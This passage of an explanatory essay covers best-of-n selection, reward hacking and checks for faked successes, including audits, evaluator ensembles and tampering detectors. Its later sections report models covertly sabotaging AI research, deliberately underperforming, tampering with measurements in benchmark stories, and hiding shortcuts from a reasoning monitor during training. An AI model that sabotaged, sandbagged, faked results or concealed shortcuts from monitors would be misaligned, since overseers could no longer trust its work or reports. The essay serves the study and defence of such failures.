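Users who can't retrain a model can approximate the KL-penalized distribution by sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which the user draws *n* samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(*r*/*β*), much as people choose pictures in Ferbach and colleagues' model.

A very small *β* gives ordinary best-of-*n*, and a very large one gives an unselected sample. As *n* grows, the results approach the penalized distribution, and the upper bound on their distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. This guarantee is useful only for fairly gentle selection. With scores between 0 and 1, 100 samples are enough to guarantee a distance within 0.014 nats when *β* = 0.5, but about 400,000 are needed when *β* = 0.1.

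The method also limits each sample's probability. A top-scoring sample competes with *n* − 1 others that each have a weight of at least 1, so it can become at most this many times as likely:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × exp(−1/*β*)]

With 100 samples, the limit is about 7 at *β* = 0.5 and nearly 100 at *β* = 0.1. Soft best-of-*n* therefore can't make a one-in-a-million fake common, which a bare KL cap allows. But it doesn't distinguish fakes, whether typical or unusual, from genuine successes, so a fake with a higher score is still more likely to be picked.

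In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) worked out when softer selection helps by studying regret, the gap between the true value of what a method returns and the best possible value. Ordinary best-of-*n* has the better guarantee if the evaluator is perfect. If it isn't, the guarantee for best-of-*n* depends on the evaluator's largest error on any answer. The guarantee for soft best-of-*n* depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, so one wildly overrated answer weakens the guarantee less. Softer selection also passes up some good answers, so the best *β* is an intermediate one. Finding it from the theory requires knowing how large the errors are, and a better guarantee doesn't always mean better results.

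In one experiment, a language model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts from a safety test set, and another language model's ratings served as the measure of true quality. With a weak reward model, best-of-*n* gave worse answers at large *n*, and softer selection reduced this decline. A faked answer that the judge also rated highly would have counted as a success.

Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four levels of softness in selecting among 75 candidate actions. No single level was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

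### Best-of-Poisson and finding the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces best-of-Poisson, a method with one setting, *μ*. A user draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average *μ*, adds 1, and runs best-of-*n* with that many samples. If each score is replaced by its percentile, the result stays within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalized distribution with the same average score. The method can make a sample at most *μ* + 1 times as likely, which is also the average number of samples drawn. It approximates the penalized distribution with little computation, but it is no better than best-of-*n* at distinguishing fakes from real successes.

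The same researchers developed HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing *μ*, *n* or *β*. It uses answers whose scores and true quality are known to calculate where stronger selection would stop improving true quality. In one test, small reward models trained on partly mislabeled comparisons ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model supplied the true quality. Soft best-of-*n* with a tuned *β* reached the peak in true quality and avoided the decline that came with stronger selection. When a reward model was always misleading, HedgeTune correctly gave no selection as the best setting.

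HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This holds for best-of-*n* if true quality changes direction at most once as scores rise, but the paper incorrectly states it for any true reward. Suppose the only wrong answers are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of score and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-*n* accuracy is then 80% with one sample, 70% with three, 97% with 25 and 37% with 1,000. Someone who relied on the theorem and saw accuracy fall and then recover would wrongly conclude that more samples could only help.

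The calibration answers also have to include some fakes, and the user has to recognize them. If one answer in 100,000 is fake, a set of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A typical-looking fake causes no special difficulty if whoever measures true quality can detect it, but one that fools both them and the predictor will make stronger selection look beneficial.

### A penalty that punishes extremes

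Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the squares of the changes in probability instead of their logarithms. A sample that becomes 1,000 times as likely therefore adds far more to the penalty. The best distribution is:

*b*(*a*) × max[0, (*r*(*a*) − *λ*)/*β*]

Here *λ* is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Samples that score below it are never returned, and above it the factor rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1, no sample can become more than 1 + 1/*β* times as likely. At *β* = 0.1 this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the exponential formula.

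To sample from this distribution, a user draws a batch to estimate *λ*, then goes through samples one at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to its factor. If the user accepts none, the method returns an unselected sample.

Huang and colleagues' guarantees depend on the evaluator's mean squared error and on coverage, which measures how well the base distribution already covers good answers. Both are simple if the evaluator's only errors are fakes that score 1 but are worth 0. The mean squared error is then *f*, and the coverage number for a method that returns only genuine successes is 1/*g*. Ignoring constant factors, the chi-squared method loses at most:

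√(*f*/*g*) + *β*/*g* + *f*/*β*

The last term has the same form as the quantilizer's limit of *f*/*q*. None of the terms grows with the number of samples, but the corresponding limit for best-of-*n* contains √(*nf*), which does. Huang and colleagues also proved that no method that only draws and scores samples can guarantee a loss much below the first term.

The best *β* is √(*fg*), which makes all three terms equal. If *f* is one in a million and *g* is one in 100, each term is 0.01. If *f* is one in 1,000 and *g* stays the same, each is about 0.32, so the guarantee is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Users need estimates of *f* and *g* to set *β*. The method also treats typical and unusual fakes alike.

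Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions, tuning *β* according to the results. With a small language model and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade school math by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the best reward model, best-of-*n* raised accuracy by 13.1%, slightly more than the chi-squared method's 12.4%. Many differences were within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that questions with only right or wrong answers suit best-of-*n* unusually well.

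### Distrusting unfamiliar samples

The penalties so far depend on a sample's score and on how much more likely selection makes it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of individual samples that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The user then picks the sample with the highest value of:

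score − *λ* × prediction error

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network requires only prompts and the model's own answers, not labels showing which answers are right. Yu and colleagues proved that the method beats best-of-*n* in a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of an answer's features.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per question. The network was trained only on grade school math. The table shows accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512.

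| Questions | Score alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school math | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder math | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on grade school math and mixed reasoning. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so avoiding a bad evaluator accounted for much of the benefit there.

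Familiar formatting may explain part of the gain too. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the requested format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The method also depends on the network being a limited predictor. Larger networks predicted the activations more accurately but picked worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unfamiliar answers well.

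This approach can catch a fake that scores well because of strange text or an unusual layout. It doesn't catch one that looks typical, such as a pupil's neat but empty working or a refrigerator log that reads 4 °C every morning, so a spoofer who knew about the penalty could avoid it by writing something ordinary. It may also favor such a fake over a genuine success, because a correct solution to a hard problem can be more unusual than a conventional wrong one.

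## Checks that can tell real results from faked ones

Penalties and softer selection don't remove fakes that look like ordinary good samples. To remove those, the user needs another check, one that fakes fail more often than real successes do.

Suppose a fake passes the new check with probability *s* and a genuine success passes it with probability *h*. Before the check, the odds of a fake among accepted samples are *f*/*g*. Afterwards they are:

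*f*/*g* × *s*/*h*

If there is one fake for every ten genuine successes, a check with *s* = 10% and *h* = 90% cuts the share of fakes from 9.1% to 1.1%. If there are ten fakes for every genuine success, the same check cuts it only from 91% to 53%.

How much a check changes the odds that a passing sample is fake depends only on the ratio of the rates at which fakes and genuine successes pass. A check that passes 1% of fakes and 2% of genuine successes halves those odds, and so does one that passes half of the fakes and every genuine success. But the first check rejects 98% of the genuine successes.

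A check does harm when *s* is larger than *h*. A spoofer passes everything, so if only half of the genuine successes pass a check, passing it doubles the odds of a spoofer. Ordinary fakes can have the same effect. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes simple models in which more evidence for a claim makes the claim less likely to be true. Suppose a coding agent could run all its tests in a minute but reports only that one of them passed. An agent with a working program would usually have reported the full run, so this report makes it more likely that the program is broken.

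### Asking for more observations

To confirm that an alignment textbook is real, Hubinger and colleagues would ask for news reports about it, repeated sightings online, and signed testimonials. They call this "getting more cameras".

This should work well against jokes and fiction. Suppose half of all real textbooks would attract such news reports and testimonials, but only one joke in 1,000 would. Relative to a real textbook, the condition would cut the odds of a joke by a factor of 500 but double the odds of a spoofer.

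The safest observations to add are therefore ones that nearly every real success would produce, such as the textbook still being online the next day.

Signed testimonials are harder to fake than news reports because a forger needs the researcher's secret key. But a valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the testimonial, so it would still be valid if a spoofer had fooled the researcher.

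The user who writes the prompt doesn't have the signing keys either, so they can't produce a valid signature. Hubinger and colleagues point out that some things are much easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. A capable predictor might detect an invalid signature and infer that the text is a prompt. The user could leave the signature out for the predictor to fill in, but a gap exactly where the signature belongs might also reveal that the text is a prompt.

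### Witnesses who share a mistake

If several checks make independent errors, their effects on the odds multiply, so three checks that each cut the odds of a fake to a fifth together cut them to 1/125. If one cause can make all the checks fail together, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a result is real.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked this out for police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and tried to pick out the perpetrator. In that experiment, 48% of witnesses failed to identify the perpetrator when they were in the line-up, and 80% picked someone even when the perpetrator was absent. In a six-person line-up without the perpetrator, an innocent suspect would therefore have a 13.3% chance of being picked.

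Gunn and colleagues then added a small chance that the line-up is biased, for example because nobody else in it matches the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The table gives the probability of guilt when every witness picks the suspect, starting from a 50% chance of guilt.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
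|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt is highest when five witnesses agree, and ten witnesses in agreement are less convincing than three. If one in 100 is biased, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

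Confidence falls because witnesses rarely all agree in a fair line-up. Even when the suspect is guilty, the chance that all ten witnesses pick them is only about 0.14% in a fair line-up, compared with 35% in a biased one. Some disagreement is therefore reassuring. If one line-up in 100 is biased, guilt is 99.5% probable when seven of ten witnesses pick the suspect, and far less probable when all ten do.

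Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict.

The result depends on the assumption that a biased line-up reveals nothing about guilt. In a similar example about testing ancient pottery, Gunn and colleagues note that if the faulty test still gives a little information, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again.

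Perfect records can be suspicious. Real refrigerator temperatures vary, so a log that reads 4 °C every morning is more typical of an invented log than a real one. This check helps only against careless fakes, because a cook who knows about it can write 3 °C or 5 °C now and then.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, unlike unit tests and language-model judges. Because *s* is zero for an oracle, a low *h* matters little. If the checker rejects some good proofs or runs out of time on them, the user can keep sampling until one passes.

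Proof checkers are programs and can contain bugs, so *s* may not be exactly zero. This matters most for very hard theorems, where real proofs are rare. If one sample in a billion is a real proof and one in 100 million exploits a bug, 91% of the accepted samples are fake.

A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts lists, with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. People can check a short statement more easily than a long proof, and they need to check it only once if they settle on it before sampling. If a model also writes the statement, the statement can look right without requiring what the user wants.

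Hubinger and colleagues consider defending against spoofers by allowing only machine-checkable proofs as output. The user would accept that the predicted author might be a malign AI, and hope that no valid proof can do harm. They doubt this would work, because people know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI, and the checking process would probably have weaknesses, especially if people read the output.

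### Hidden tests

Hidden tests cover many more tasks. HumanEval+, for example, exposed wrong programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests. But they catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for, and an agent that can find the test files may be able to cheat on them too.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked the models to follow conventions for naming variables, adding comments and limiting line length, which neither set of tests measures. For every model and every measure of style, programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones followed these conventions less well. Checking style would therefore have lowered the share of fakes somewhat, although code that follows the conventions isn't necessarily correct.

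### Random audits

An audit can use checks that would be impractical to run on every result, such as having an expert repeat the work. Auditing 5% of results removes at most about 5% of the fakes, so audits are mainly useful for estimating how common fakes are. To be 95% confident that fakes make up less than 1% of accepted results, an auditor has to check about 300 of those results at random and find no fakes. If the auditor recognizes only half of all fakes, the same 300 clean audits support only the conclusion that fakes make up less than about 2%.

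The result also depends on what auditors can see. In Luo and colleagues' study of automated research systems, a language model detected hidden flaws much better when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. Assuming it was as likely to pass flawed work as to flag sound work, *s*/*h* was about 0.35 with the logs and code and 0.96 without them.

Even complete logs may need interpretation. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research that they objected to. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. The investigators read a model's written reasoning to judge whether it had recognized the harm. They treated this reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They also compared similar runs to see what changed the behavior.

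Auditors can estimate *s* by testing their check on known fakes. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, traces a similar idea to Francis Bacon, who advised checking that a property is absent where it should be. Zhong and colleagues' impossible programming tasks can supply known fakes, because every pass on them is fake. But such a test measures *s* only for the kinds of fake it includes.

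### Several evaluators

A user can also require approval from several evaluators, such as different language models. Suppose that fakes and genuine successes are equally common at the start, and that 1% of fakes fool every evaluator. Each evaluator passes 90% of genuine successes and 20% of the other fakes, independently of the other evaluators.

If approval must be unanimous, three evaluators reduce the share of fakes from 50% to 2.4%, and five reduce it to 1.7%. The share rises to 2.8% with ten evaluators and 7.6% with twenty. By then nearly all the remaining fakes fool every evaluator, and each added evaluator rejects another tenth of the genuine successes that are left. With 44 evaluators, the share of fakes is higher than with no check.

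A majority vote avoids this problem because a genuine success almost always wins a majority. With 21 evaluators, the share of fakes is about 1%, which is lower than a unanimity rule can achieve with any number of evaluators. Neither rule catches fakes that fool every evaluator, so adding an evaluator with different blind spots is more useful than adding more of the same kind.

This may be difficult in practice. Even people and a reward model would probably share some errors, since harder misconceptions misled both in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

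### Detecting tampered measurements

The checks so far look at the output or at records of how it was produced. Another approach uses what the predictor itself represents about tampering. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets to test such methods. They define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to make it look as if a good outcome has happened when it hasn't.

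One dataset turns the diamond-in-the-vault example into short computer programs. In each program, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber each change the list or the code around it. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and something called a diamond. In one fake, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code rewrites the shininess and name measurements so they always report a diamond.

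In another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analyzing the transactions. In one story, the AI builds a fake version of the bank's website and sends the auditor a deceptive email. Roger and colleagues also included stories in which the AI really makes money by hacking or forgery, so a detector couldn't succeed just by looking for suspicious behavior.

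A detector learns from two sets of examples. In the trusted set, the situations are simple enough that people can rule out tampering, so the measurements are always right. In the untrusted set, the measurements may be wrong, and nothing marks the examples where they are. The rules "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements show a diamond" fit the trusted set equally well. Ordinary training may therefore teach the detector the second rule, which every successful fake satisfies.

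On most of the datasets, the best methods beat simple baselines but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers planted the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well these methods would detect tampering that a model produced on its own.

Later studies have also tested their methods only on models that weren't built to resist them. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) surveys these studies, which try to recover what a model knows but doesn't reveal. In one of the more successful, Ryd and colleagues (2026) worked with models that underperformed on purpose, either because of a prompt or because they were trained to do well only when given a password. Training them with help from a weaker model recovered almost all of their hidden ability.

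Another kind of detector looks for benchmark scores that are high because the model was trained on the test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared such detectors on six benchmarks using AUROC, the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one used in training and one not. Guessing gives 50%. In one set of tests, three methods averaged between 47% and 57%, and a fourth, which compares the model with a reference model, averaged about 88%.

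A detector with an AUROC of 88% can still let many fakes through. If its scores for genuine successes and fakes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 90% of genuine successes also lets through about 35% of fakes, so *s*/*h* is about 0.39. With an AUROC of 99%, a threshold that keeps 90% of genuine successes lets through about 2% of fakes.

### Selecting on the check

Once a user has filtered samples with a check, running the same check again rejects nothing, so it can't show how many fakes are left. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have seen none of the false positives if they had used HumanEval's original tests both to select programs and to grade them.

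To measure the remaining fakes, the user has to keep another check out of the selection. This can be hard because a check can affect the selection even if no model ever sees it. For example, if a developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that does best on the hidden tests, those tests have become part of the selection.

Ranking and training can weaken a check further, because they may favor the fakes that pass it. If a developer rewarded tidy code, a model could learn to write wrong programs with neat names and comments, and tidiness would no longer help identify them.

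Google observed a change of this kind during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

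A monitor that rejects any answer whose reasoning mentions a shortcut would have missed 11.2% of shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If honest answers never trigger the monitor, *s*/*h* rose from 0.11 to 0.36. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, the number that got past the monitor would have roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

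Training changed the model itself, so silent shortcuts became a larger share of all its shortcuts even before anyone selected among its answers. If Google had instead drawn answers from the original model and discarded those that mentioned a shortcut, the ratio of silent shortcuts to honest answers would have stayed the same.

Training can also make a check more useful. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, a 2025 research roundup, describes a method that teaches models to acknowledge in their reasoning when they exploit a flaw in the evaluation. The method reduced undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. A monitor can then reject most answers that rely on such exploits, but if developers train the model against that monitor, they again reward it for leaving the exploit out of its reasoning.
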